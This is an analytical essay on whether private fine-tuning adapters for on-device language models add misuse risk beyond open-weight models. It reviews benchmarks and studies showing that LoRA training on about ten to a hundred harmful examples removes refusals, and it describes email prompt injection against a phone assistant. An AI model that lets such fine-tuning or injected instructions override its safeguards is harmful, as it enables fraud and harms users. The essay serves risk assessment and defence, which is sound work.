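A fixed date is useful for tracking how far the risk has risen, but less useful for deciding what to do about a particular tool. If Derek can download a model today that doesn't refuse requests, a comparison with 2021 won't show whether withholding the phone tool would stop him. OpenAI defines some dangerous capabilities by comparison with 2021, but can adjust its safeguards in response to what a rival does now. Those safeguards could therefore weaken over time. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than that rival, but this minimum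 falls if the rival becomes less careful.

Another answer is to add up the effects of many releases instead of judging each one separately. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the combined growth in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. For private adapters, someone would have to estimate the total harm from all such tools since a chosen date. This would be difficult because phone makers can't see how people use the adapters. A company could train some sample adapters and measure how often the models still refused, but it would have to guess how many customers had similar ones. It also wouldn't know much about its competitors' customers, so a regulator or research institute might be better placed to make the estimate.

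Developers or regulators could also set an absolute limit. Toh and Jain propose a level of capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system, regardless of who would have access to it. This limit doesn't depend on what others have already released, so a series of small steps can't shift it. But a company's limit may achieve little if its competitors ignore it. This problem led Anthropic to change its policy.

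An absolute limit on capability would probably not affect private adapters. Toh and Jain think that even open weights are appropriate for models with deliberately limited capability, because the harm anyone could do with them is limited. The main worry about a phone tool is that it might cause many small harms, and the total could be high even if no single phone came near the limit.

### A broader test of acceptable risk

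In their November 2026 guide, Tse and colleagues compare a model with existing tools but also ask whether the total risk is more than society can handle. Their answer depends on where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand and recover from the damage. They consider the risk unacceptable when the first three together outweigh society's resilience. The same model might therefore be acceptable in a country whose banks are good at stopping fraud but not in one whose banks are bad at it.

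This approach avoids treating a release as safe because it is only slightly riskier than the previous one. But Tse and colleagues rely on an overall judgement instead of a formula, so two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Z.AI also has an interest in where the threshold lies, because it releases open-weight models.

Comparisons still affect how much caution they recommend. If a model only repeats what cheap and accessible tools can do, they consider its added risk minimal. For a model far less capable than the most advanced closed ones, they think simplified testing and self-regulation are enough. However, they don't think a comparison at release is enough, because people can fine-tune the model later. They want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by altering it, and to repeat the affected tests after any important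 change to the model or how it is released.

The results place a model in one of three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model. They should restrict a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, for example to vetted researchers first. They should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

The guide covers only open-weight models close to the most advanced ones available, so it doesn't apply to a small closed model on a phone. But a phone maker could use the same approach before launching a private adapter tool, by training the most harmful adapters it can and testing those, not just the model that comes with the phone. A small model might well end up in the green zone even with those adapters. If the model turned out to be riskier than expected, the company could restrict the tool to vetted users or remove it in a later update.

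## Can a closed on-device model do harm that open-weight models cannot?

In the formula for added harm, c is above one only if the adapted phone model is more dangerous than an open-weight model that never refuses. Private adapters would then add harm even if every user would otherwise have used an open-weight model.

The models now built into phones and PCs don't seem very capable. Open-weight models of the same size do about as well on tests, and a home computer can run larger ones. If a phone's model can do harm that an open-weight model can't, the most likely reason is that it is built into the operating system, where it may be able to read the owner's messages or operate other apps.

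### Models of the same size

In 2025, Apple compared its on-device model with four small open-weight models, two from Alibaba (Qwen) and two from Google (Gemma). One test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Another test, MGSM, has school maths problems in several languages.

| Model | Can anyone download the weights? | MMLU | MGSM |
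|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model, uncompressed | No | 67.85 | 74.91 |
| Apple's on-device model, compressed | No | 64.4 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Yes | 66.37 | 64.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Yes | 62.81 | 74.74 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | Yes | 57.84 | 77.77 |
| Qwen-3-4B | Yes | 75.10 | 82.97 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | 84.88 | 90.34 |
| Qwen-3-235B | Yes | 87.52 | 92.00 |
| GPT-4o | No | 85.70 | 90.30 |

On MMLU, Apple's uncompressed model scored higher than three of the four small open models and clearly lower than Qwen-3-4B. The version on people's phones, compressed to 2 bits per weight, also scored lower than Qwen-2.5-3B. This comparison isn't quite fair, because an open model would also lose some quality if compressed to fit a phone, and Apple doesn't give MMLU scores for compressed rivals. Apple says its model beats Gemma-3n-E4B on maths, but in its own table Gemma-3n-E4B is about three points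 ahead.

Apple also asked people to compare the models' replies side by side. It reports that its model did well against Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3n and was competitive with the other two. These gaps would matter little to Derek, who wants help with scam emails, because any of the five small models can probably write a polite paragraph about an unpaid bill.

Small open models have improved since then. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compares 41 compressed models that were small enough for a phone in August 2026. Its five tests measured how well each model used software tools, followed instructions, recalled facts, answered graduate-level science questions and solved competition maths problems. Two models with roughly three billion weights, Nanbeige4.2-3B and LFM2.5-2.6B, shared the top average score of 63, just ahead of models about three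 times their size. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67% on the science questions and 96% on the maths. Artificial Analysis worked with Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, but ran these tests itself.

Of the 41 models, 33 ran on an iPhone 17 Pro, so Derek could use an open model without a computer, though it might be slow. Nanbeige4.2-3B took 21 seconds over a standard short task, and its average score fell from 63 to 18 when Artificial Analysis limited each answer to what the phone could generate in a minute. A built-in model that the phone maker has tuned for its own chip could therefore be more useful on a phone than an open model with better scores. But a home computer can run the same open model faster, and someone writing scam emails can wait for slow answers.

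Artificial Analysis didn't include Apple's models or Gemini Nano, so its results can't show whether the built-in models have kept up.

### Apple's 2026 models

In 2026, Apple replaced its on-device model with two new ones developed in collaboration with Google. The smaller one, AFM 3 Core, has three billion weights, like its predecessor. In side-by-side tests, Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Core's text replies on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%, with no preference on about 31%. This is a clear improvement, but Apple compared the new model only with its own earlier one, so the tests didn't measure how it compares with open models.

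The larger model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion weights and runs only on Apple's more powerful devices. A language model normally has to fit in a device's working memory, which is fast but scarce. Apple keeps most of this model in flash storage, which also holds photos and apps. The weights are divided into groups called experts. For each prompt, a small part of the model selects the experts that seem most useful, and the device copies them into working memory alongside the weights that every prompt needs. Only one to four billion weights are active at a time. The model can change its selection while it writes, but copying experts is too slow to do for every word.

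Apple published results for Core Advanced only on speech and dictation. It promised a technical report with benchmarks for later in the summer, but the report doesn't appear to have come out. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article on the new models, also lists the model's benchmark performance as undisclosed.

In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) independently tested Core Advanced alongside open models on a MacBook Pro with 48 gigabytes of memory. Apple's licence forbids taking its software apart, so he measured what he could from outside, such as memory use, power and the quality of the answers. Core Advanced came last of four on 20 maths problems, but it used about a third of the energy of the best open version he ran. Shortly after a long request, Core Advanced and its safety models together held about 2 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 15 for an open model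 of the same class. The file containing its experts takes up 4.95 gigabytes, or about 2 bits per weight.

Twenty problems is a small test, and maths is a poor measure of this model because, as Simon points out, Apple tells app makers not to use it for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. It might do better at writing, which is what both Ruth and Derek want. Still, the result gives no reason to think that Apple has a secret lead. Apple seems to have focused its engineering on making a mid-sized model run in less memory. That helps people with ordinary laptops, but a computer with more memory could already do anything it makes possible.

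Apple's toolkit doesn't work with either of these models, so any estimate of what an adapted AFM 3 could do is a guess.

### Closed models with open relatives

The comparison with open models is much easier for Google's phones. McCullough (2026) announced in *Gemma 4* that Google's open-weight Gemma 4 is the base model for Gemini Nano 4, the next version of its built-in model. Google planned to launch Nano 4 on new flagship Android devices later in 2026. Gemma 4 has a permissive Apache licence, so anyone can download it, change it and share the result.

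Google offered the new model for early testing in two sizes. The open versions, E2B and E4B, are named for their effective sizes of two and four billion weights. Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) matches them to Nano 4 Fast and Nano 4 Full, and gives their sizes as 4.2 and 5.9 gigabytes. Google told app makers that code written for Gemma 4 would automatically work on phones with Nano 4, and that extra optimisation would make it run more efficiently there.

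Android Authority's reviewer tried the preview on a Pixel 10 Pro XL. When asked to solve 3x + 27 = 48 without showing any working, the older Nano 3 answered 8, while both versions of Nano 4 correctly answered 7. All three miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The Full version gave the best answers but produced only about five tokens a second, roughly a slow reader's pace.

If Google let Derek train a private adapter on Nano 4, he would get a model much like Gemma 4, which he could already download. The two may not have identical weights, since Google optimises Nano for phones and could give it different safety training. But it's hard to see what dangerous ability Nano 4 could have that Gemma 4 lacks. In April, the phone version was more limited. Gemma 4 was designed to use software tools, but Google had not yet made this available to apps using the Nano 4 preview.

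The relationship between Nano 4 and Gemma 4 also helps researchers measure how an adapter might affect Nano 4. They usually can't get a closed model's weights, but here they could train and test adapters on Gemma 4, then check a smaller number of results on the phone. Google could help by publishing the differences between the two models' safety training.

Microsoft's Phi Silica also has an open relative. Microsoft has described it as a derivative of Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-weight model that anyone can download. Microsoft may have changed Phi Silica considerably since then, and Phi-3.5-mini is now quite old, so the match is probably looser than Google's. Apple publishes no open version of its on-device model, but *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled the AFM 3 models from Google's Gemini models, meaning it trained them to imitate the larger models' output. Apple's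 closed models may therefore have quite a lot in common with Google's, though outsiders can't tell how much.

### What a home computer can run

Derek can choose a larger model than the one on his phone. A model with 20 billion weights stored at 4 bits each needs about 10 gigabytes of memory, plus some for the conversation. The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models is about this size and was designed to run in 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have.

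Qwen-3-235B would need about 118 gigabytes of memory at the same precision, which only very expensive home machines have. In Apple's 2025 comparison, it scored 87.52 on MMLU, slightly above the closed GPT-4o and far above the compressed iPhone model, which scored 64.4.

People who worry about open-weight models usually discuss a different gap, how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put this lag at less than a year and reported that it had shortened over time. If a developer such as OpenAI holds back a model with a new dangerous ability, the lag suggests how long society has before people can download something similar.

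Open models' lag behind the leading closed models matters much less for a phone, because the leading models run in data centres and a phone's model is far less capable. Even if open models were two years behind the leaders instead of one, Gemini Nano 4 would still have about the same abilities as Gemma 4, which Derek could still download. The phone would be the more dangerous option only if its model were better than the best open model he could run at home.

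Some phone assistants hand difficult requests to a much larger model on a server. A private adapter on the phone doesn't change that larger model, which keeps its own refusals. Apple also requires app makers to select its server model explicitly, according to Simon, so an app using the on-device model doesn't switch to the larger one by accident.

### Testing for a dangerous gap

Scores on MMLU and maths problems are indirect evidence about harm. A more direct method is to make both models as dangerous as possible and compare them. OpenAI did something like this in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss.

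OpenAI's researchers reasoned that someone would fine-tune gpt-oss for harmful purposes, so they first trained the larger gpt-oss model themselves to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared these versions with closed models and with open models that were already available.

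The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier much. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

A phone maker could add such a comparison to the worst-case adapter test that Tse and colleagues' approach suggests. The people who trained the harmful adapters would spend the same time and money altering Gemma 4 or a larger open model. Equal effort is important because the test would overstate the phone model's added risk if the open model got less work, and understate it if the phone model did. The testers should also run the phone model with and without its outer filter, since an attacker might get around the filter. No phone maker seems to have published such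 a test of private adapters.

The method has limits. OpenAI's study examined what a well-funded expert could get out of a model, not how many ordinary people would try, so the method would help estimate c for the gravest harms but not s. Its results also go out of date as phone models and open models change. Finally, OpenAI ran the study itself and had an interest in releasing the model. A phone maker testing its own model would have a similar conflict of interest, and its results would be more credible if it let outsiders repeat the tests.

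### Harms that don't need a strong model

A weaker model can still add harm, and how much its weakness matters depends on what the person is trying to do.

Building a new weapon or breaking into a well-defended network takes knowledge and long chains of correct reasoning, and small models are weak in both. In Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, the best phone-sized model answered 15% of the questions correctly. An adapter with a few tens of millions of parameters is unlikely to supply all the missing knowledge, so c is probably close to zero for harms like these.

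A model doesn't need to be good at graduate-level science to write a scam email, by contrast. Above a fairly low standard of fluency, a better model may not fool many more people. Similarly, if Ruth's son asks how to hide an eating disorder, even a small model could give him a damaging answer. For such harms, the model itself does little to keep c low, and the phone's outer filter matters more.

As an invented example, suppose that without a filter, Derek's adapted phone model would do 90% as much harm as a large open model. If the filter blocked half of that harm, c would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Private adapters would then add harm if fewer than 45% of people like Derek would otherwise have used an open-weight model. If the filter didn't recognise scams at all, c would be 0.9 and this threshold would rise to 90%.

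Apple's current filter includes two small safety models with 300 million weights each. Simon found them running in a separate process from the main model. Judging by their names, they screen requests, and checks on the output also appear in the system log. But outsiders can't tell how well these safeguards would stop fraud. In its 2025 report, Apple mentions 58 subcategories of sensitive content but names only a few, such as hate speech.

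Both sides can therefore be right about different harms. Those who think a small model adds nothing to what is already available are probably right about weapons. To make the same case about common harms that take little effort, they would need to show that the filter works or that Derek would have gone elsewhere.

### Access to messages and apps

A phone's assistant may be able to read the owner's messages, look up contacts, check the calendar and send email. If a private adapter changed the assistant itself, the assistant might use this access to do harm that an open-weight model on a separate computer could not do, because that model would lack the access.

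On Apple's system, an adapter appears to have affected only the app that loaded it. The code in *Foundation model adapter assets are invalid*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, shows an app loading its adapter, opening its own session with the adapted model and sending a prompt. Nothing in Apple's instructions suggests that the adapter could affect Siri or another company's app. Simon found that the current system still loads an adapter for each use, but these adapters are Apple's own.

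The adapted model could call tools, which are pieces of code in the app that do things like look up a friend's address. But the app maker had to write these tools, and they could access only what the phone allowed the app to access. If Derek wrote an app that read his contacts, he would have to give it permission first, whichever model it used. He could also run an open-weight model in the same app through Apple's Core AI and connect it to the same tools, so the closed model would have no extra powers.

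It is less clear what Apple will let whole models from other companies do. In *Foundation Models framework*, another forum thread, a developer asks whether Siri could use a model supplied by an app to carry out system actions, or whether the model would only work inside the app. If Apple ever allowed system actions, someone could presumably connect an open-weight model to the same functions Siri can use, and the built-in model would lose its main difference from open-weight models.

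Ruth's hypothetical phone could be designed either way. If her adapter affects only a drafting tool, it can write a bad newsletter but can't send it to anyone. The risks are greater if it affects the assistant that handles her email, because a stranger could send her a message with hidden instructions to forward her bank statements. This is called prompt injection, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. Ruth only wanted her assistant to sound like her, but the training might also make it more likely to obey such instructions.

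This harm would fall on Ruth, who isn't trying to misuse anything. She would have been safer fine-tuning an open model at home, provided she didn't connect it to her email. Plenty of software can make that connection, so the difference in risk comes from whether a model has access to her accounts rather than whether it is closed or open. The phone makes access the default for people who would never have set it up themselves.

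An adapter adds harm only where the original model would have refused or resisted, so the assistant's access to private data doesn't count by itself. For example, someone who knows their partner's passcode could ask the assistant to search the partner's messages for signs of an affair. But the assistant might well do this without an adapter, because a request to summarise messages looks harmless.

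A phone maker could avoid most of this problem by using private adapters only to write text and leaving actions to the original model. Ruth's adapter would draft a reply in her voice, and the unadapted model would decide whether to open a file or contact someone. She would lose little, since she trained the adapter for its style. The phone could also require her confirmation before it sends anything, which would help with the original model's mistakes too.

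### Speech

Core Advanced can generate speech, which could make phone scams more convincing. Apple's graders rated its voices 4.15 overall on a five-point scale, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing system. On casual, conversational text, they scored 4.24, compared with 3.82 for the existing system. Apple considers a gain of 0.1 very noticeable.

If Derek wanted to call a pensioner and pretend to be her grandson, he would need a model that could imitate a particular person's voice as well as sound natural. Apple doesn't describe Core Advanced as able to imitate particular people, and the uses it suggests to app makers, as Simon lists them, involve text. A private adapter might teach such a model a new voice if the phone maker's tool accepted recordings, which would be a good reason for the phone maker to limit the tool to text or test it separately for speech.

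Even if people could use the phone's model to clone voices, the danger wouldn't be new. One of the seven earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed was about voice-cloning scams with open models. Apple compared its voices only with its own older system, so there is no evidence that they are better than the open alternatives. The phone could still make cloning more convenient, which would lead more people to do it but wouldn't give the most determined of them any new ability.

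### If a phone's model took the lead

A closed on-device model might one day be better than any open model that people can run at home. Apple's 2026 models suggest how this could happen. Distillation lets a phone maker pass some of a huge private model's abilities to a small one, and keeping weights in flash storage lets a phone hold a model that would once have been too big for it. A company with both techniques and a very strong private model could build an on-device model that outperforms those open models.

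It would probably be hard for a closed on-device model to stay ahead of open-weight models. Open models have followed the best closed ones by less than a year, and their developers can use distillation too. Google gives away a close relative of its own phone model. A home computer also has more memory and power than a phone, so the phone's model would have to beat much larger open models. It would also have to lead in a dangerous capability, rather than in a harmless task such as summarising notifications.

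A phone maker that did find such a lead over open-weight models could withhold private adapters from its new model until testers had tried to make it dangerous. Meanwhile, it could keep allowing them on last year's model, which is known to be no better than what people can download. Apple's adapters each worked with only one version of the base model, so app makers had to train new ones after every update. Simon suspects this is why Apple stopped offering them to outsiders. But each update also gave Apple a natural point to reconsider whether to allow adapters.

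## How much do small adapters weaken refusals?

Training an adapter on about a hundred harmful examples can remove almost all of a model's refusals. Training on harmless examples weakened refusals badly in some experiments, but made no difference or strengthened them in others. Researchers seem to know least about adapters that people train on their own writing.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

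Training on 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers removed most of both models' refusals, even for harmful requests outside the training data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and the training cost less than $0.20. Ten other examples that contained nothing openly harmful had a similar effect. Training on Alpaca or Dolly, two popular collections of harmless instructions and answers, weakened refusals less, but both models still gave more harmful replies on average than before.

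Qi and colleagues mostly used full fine-tuning for Llama. When they trained a LoRA adapter on 100 harmful examples instead, the share of harmful replies rose from 0.3% to 80.6%.

Researchers have suggested two reasons why harmless data might weaken refusals. A model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something else, or training that makes it more helpful may also make it refuse less. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), other researchers later found similar safety losses in several Llama and Mistral models after training on Alpaca or on school maths problems.

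### Training meant to remove refusals

Newer models lose their refusals just as easily. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained adapters for six open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The adapters had a rank of 16, half the rank in Apple's toolkit. Before training, the models refused 91% to 100% of requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. After training on 100 harmful examples, they refused 0% to 6%. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier from Meta, rated 84% to 98% of the trained models' replies unsafe.

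Fewer examples can also weaken refusals substantially. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained adapters on only ten harmful examples and tested the models on three lists of harmful requests. Gemma-2-2B, a model small enough for a phone, complied with 71% to 78% of the requests, depending on the list. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72% to 79%, and a Qwen model twice that size with 70% to 76%, so extra size gave little protection.

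Asif and Amiri compared plain LoRA with their own method of preserving refusals, so they had an interest in plain LoRA doing badly. But Lee and colleagues found an even greater loss of refusals with 100 examples, so the general finding doesn't depend on one team.

Harmful examples can also make up a small part of the data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when 5% of the examples were explicitly harmful, attacks on two adapted models succeeded 94% to 96% of the time.

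If Derek wants a model that will write scam emails, the original model's refusals are therefore unlikely to stop him, whether he uses the phone or a home computer. The two options differ in the effort they take, the abilities of the models and the phone's outer filter.

### Why a small adapter is enough

An adapter can make only limited changes to a model, but removing refusals doesn't seem to require large ones. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of one Llama model's replies to harmful requests began with the same few words. In another experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. They infer that a refusal is often a narrow habit that depends little on the details of the request, and so is easy for later training to overwrite.

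In one test, researchers taught a Llama model to refuse in different ways, then trained it on 10,000 harmless instructions. Afterward, about 80% of its replies to AdvBench prompts were harmful if it had learned stock refusals, compared with about 61% if it had learned to explain what was wrong with each request. The more varied refusals survived better, but many still disappeared.

Lee and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the internal activity of models that had lost their refusals, so the models still had the information they would need to refuse. However, this kind of classifier worked almost as well on models that had never had safety training, so the ability to distinguish the prompts probably comes from general knowledge of language.

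They also broke down the weight changes from training into simple components. On four models, after short training runs, removing only the two largest components restored refusals. This suggests that an adapter with a much lower rank than Apple's could also remove refusals, and that a phone maker couldn't protect its model just by limiting adapters to a very small size. But on one of the models, ordinary changes to the training settings made removing those components less effective, so the damage isn't always concentrated in so few components.

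### Ordinary task data

Asif and Amiri tested whether training an adapter for an ordinary task unintentionally weakens refusals. After training on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, Gemma-2-2B complied with 39% to 46% of harmful requests, and Llama-3.1-8B with 34% to 39%. Training the Llama model on medical questions or general instructions gave similar results. In another of their training runs, the Llama model complied with 7% before training.

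*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with the same Llama model and maths problems. The share of harmful replies to 1,840 unsafe questions rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. Asif and Amiri's compliance and refusal rates always add up to 100%, so they seem to have counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard to judge whether each reply was harmful. A model can answer a question about drugs by explaining the dangers, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both compliance and harm in models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally more common.

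The teams also trained differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried several settings and reported the version that was best at maths, because a developer would probably use that one. Their results are therefore a better guide to what would happen if someone trained an adapter carefully. Oddly, in Asif and Amiri's figures, 48% of Gemma's replies to AdvBench got the highest or nearly the highest harm rating after the maths training, yet only 42% counted as successful attacks.

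Other experiments are just as hard to reconcile. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports much weaker refusals after LoRA training on ordinary tasks. In a comparison run in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), training on 100 ordinary examples had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, LoRA training on harmless data made a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the same size as Apple's smaller on-device model, refuse more often.

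| Source | Model | Harmless training data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | Harmful requests not refused | 7% in a related run | 34–39% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | Replies rated harmful | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen-3-4B | School maths | Replies rated harmful | 27.0% | 8.5% |
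| *HyperSafe* | Two models | Various ordinary tasks | Harmful rate | 1–5% | 19–31% |
| *Safety Offset Learning* | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 general instructions | Harm score | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* | Llama, 3 billion weights | Harmless data | Requests refused | 82% | 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 10,000 general instructions | Harmful replies | 7.6% | 48.5% |

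The Vicuna result comes from a model that Zhang and colleagues had themselves trained to refuse. A phone maker's model has probably had much more safety training, so it might keep more of its refusals.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that models generally became less safe during the first one or two passes through the training examples, then safer during later passes. The researchers don't know why. If the same happens on phones, a tool that trains only briefly to save time and battery might stop when the model is least safe. Nobody seems to have tested this.

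The choice of test questions can even reverse the result. After the maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one list of questions and less safe on another. A phone maker could truthfully report only the better result to reassure its customers, so it would be important to publish results from several lists.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight published models from the Llama-3.2-1B family with the official instruction-tuned version. On average, the eight scored 4.9 points lower for safety. The largest gap, 17.5 points, was for the base model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. The other seven, which other people had fine-tuned, scored an average of 3.1 points lower, with a median gap of 2.0 points. One of them scored 6.2 points higher than the official version. A smaller group based on Qwen3-1.7B showed no average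 loss of safety.

This is useful evidence from outside the laboratory, but Han and Takahashi didn't choose the models at random. They favoured well-documented ones and included some that had been made unsafe on purpose. A model called Abliterated, a common name for models whose refusals have been deliberately removed, scored only 1.9 points below the official version. The safety score, which combines five tests, may therefore miss a lot of refusal loss in models this small.

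The experiments show that training on harmless data can weaken refusals, but they don't give a typical figure that a phone maker could rely on. This matters because the formula for added harm counts people whose models have lost their refusals. Derek is one of these people, but Ruth's model might keep most of its refusals. Suppose the original model answers 5 in every 100 harmful requests and her adapted model answers 7. Her adapter adds only 2 harmful answers per 100 requests, so counting her model as one that never refuses would greatly overstate the risk. If the adapted model answered 40, the adapter would add 35.

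### One person's writing and preferences

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an adapter on one person's own messages and then measures refusals. The closest research uses fictional characters, artificial styles or people's preferences between answers.

In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), researchers fine-tuned 95 models to play particular characters, and the models' average safety score on AdvBench fell from 98.5 to 74.8. This gives some reason for concern, since learning to talk like a character resembles learning to write like Ruth. But her adapter might weaken refusals less, because a model that plays a character may learn to go along with whatever the scene requires, while hers would learn to turn a short brief into a newsletter.

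*When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) found that training a model on superficial patterns of style makes it less safe on harmful requests written in that style. If the same applies to Ruth's adapter, it might be least safe on requests that look like her training examples, such as a brief for a newsletter that explains how to make a dangerous drug. A test with ordinary harmful questions could miss this.

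The paper's remedy is to add safety examples during fine-tuning. A phone maker could build this into its tool without seeing Ruth's emails, because the safety examples would come from the company. The tool might also be able to rewrite these examples automatically in her style on the phone, though this is speculation.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of predicting which of two answers a particular person would prefer. Most used reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. Developers can use these scores to train a language model. The paper found that personalisation could reduce performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. The losses were worse with artificial users, but performance stayed stable with real people's judgements of summaries.

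These losses were measured on a reward model, which scores responses rather than writing them, so they don't show how often Ruth's model would refuse. But they suggest that results from invented users may exaggerate the danger from real ones, at least when real users only choose between summaries.

Ruth's emails could also contain harmful material by accident. If 5% of her eight hundred examples were harmful, she would have forty, well above the ten that Asif and Amiri used. But those experiments used harmful requests followed by compliant answers, unlike an angry email or a joke about poisoning her boss. A scam email that someone sent her wouldn't be among her own writing. Her newsletters would probably contain very few examples that taught a model to comply, though a crime novelist's drafts might contain more.

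### Answers that comply but don't help

A model that stops refusing isn't necessarily good at helping people do harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a fine-tuned model's abilities alongside its safety, because a safety score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model still gives sensible answers.

Their clearest evidence comes from models trained on multiple-choice science questions, where the correct reply was a single letter. Many of the models' replies to unsafe questions were also single letters or otherwise made no sense, and Llama Guard wrongly classified many of these as unsafe. These errors inflated the measured share of harmful replies, which rose from 27% to 49% for Qwen-3-4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen-3-8B.

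This shows that automatic tests can exaggerate refusal loss, especially after training on a narrow format. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking how coherent the replies are alongside safety. But they didn't measure how useful the harmful answers would be to a criminal, so their results don't show how much less dangerous a badly written answer is.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on whether harmful answers are useful. They ran all 520 AdvBench requests through a Llama model with no safety training and judged the replies in several ways. Llama Guard flagged 92.5% of the replies as unsafe, but only 27.5% contained specific information that someone could act on. For a version that had learned stock refusals, Llama Guard flagged only 44.6%, but the share containing such information was almost as high, at 23.5%. On this evidence, a large fall in refusals may cause only a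 small rise in harmful answers that someone could use.

The model without safety training also hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which may explain some of its unhelpful answers. An adapted phone model would start from a model that already follows instructions well, so its harmful answers might be more useful. Lee and colleagues' results are also less reassuring about deliberate attacks, since a separate check of coherence showed that their adapted models didn't simply produce nonsense.

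An open-weight model of the same size would probably give equally poor answers after the same training, so poor answers alone don't make the phone safer than a home computer. If only a quarter of Derek's answers were useful on either device, the harm from the phone and from the open-weight model would fall by the same proportion, and c would stay the same.

### Closed and open models of the same size

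Researchers don't seem to have compared how quickly a closed on-device model and an open-weight model of the same size lose their refusals. There is no obvious reason why keeping the weights private would make refusals last longer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, and it still lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on ten examples.

Models of the same size can still differ in how much fine-tuning weakens their refusals. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that harmless data does more damage when it resembles the model's safety-training data. A phone maker knows what data it used for safety training, so it could check whether emails or other common kinds of personal writing are too similar. This would give it an advantage over the publisher of an open-weight model only if it used the results to change the tool.

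Compressing a model to 2 bits per weight, as Apple does, could make its refusals easier or harder for an adapter to weaken, or make no difference. Results from uncompressed open-weight models wouldn't show which, and there seem to be no refusal tests of adapters on models compressed this much.

A more practical difference is that the phone maker writes the training tool and can build in protections. Asif and Amiri's method discourages changes to the internal activity linked to refusal. After maths training, it kept Llama's compliance with harmful requests at 3.5% to 5%, with maths accuracy only 1.7 points lower than with plain LoRA. Lee and colleagues froze the layers that seemed most important for refusals. A Llama model trained this way still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of the training examples were harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% were harmful.

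Freezing could therefore help someone like Ruth, whose data contains a few bad examples, but Derek could defeat it by adding more harmful examples. With 100 of them, freezing failed on all six models Lee and colleagues tested.

Such protections can also make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished adapter to preserve safety. It usually reduced the share of harmful replies, but often made the model somewhat less accurate. When they trained Qwen-3-8B on science questions, however, SafeLoRA reduced both accuracy and safety. A phone maker would therefore have to test the protection on its own model.

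Ruth could use the same methods at home, but she would have to know about them. A phone tool could turn them on by default, so a carefully designed one might leave her with a safer model than home fine-tuning would. This is an inference, since nobody has tested such a tool. It also assumes that users can't change the training code, which app makers could do with Apple's toolkit.

### What an unchanged filter would still catch

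An adapter doesn't change the outer filter or what the user types, so a filter that checks prompts should recognise harmful requests as well as it did before. A filter that checks replies is less certain to work as well, because an adapter can change their wording or format. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' single-letter answers show that a classifier can misjudge unusual text.

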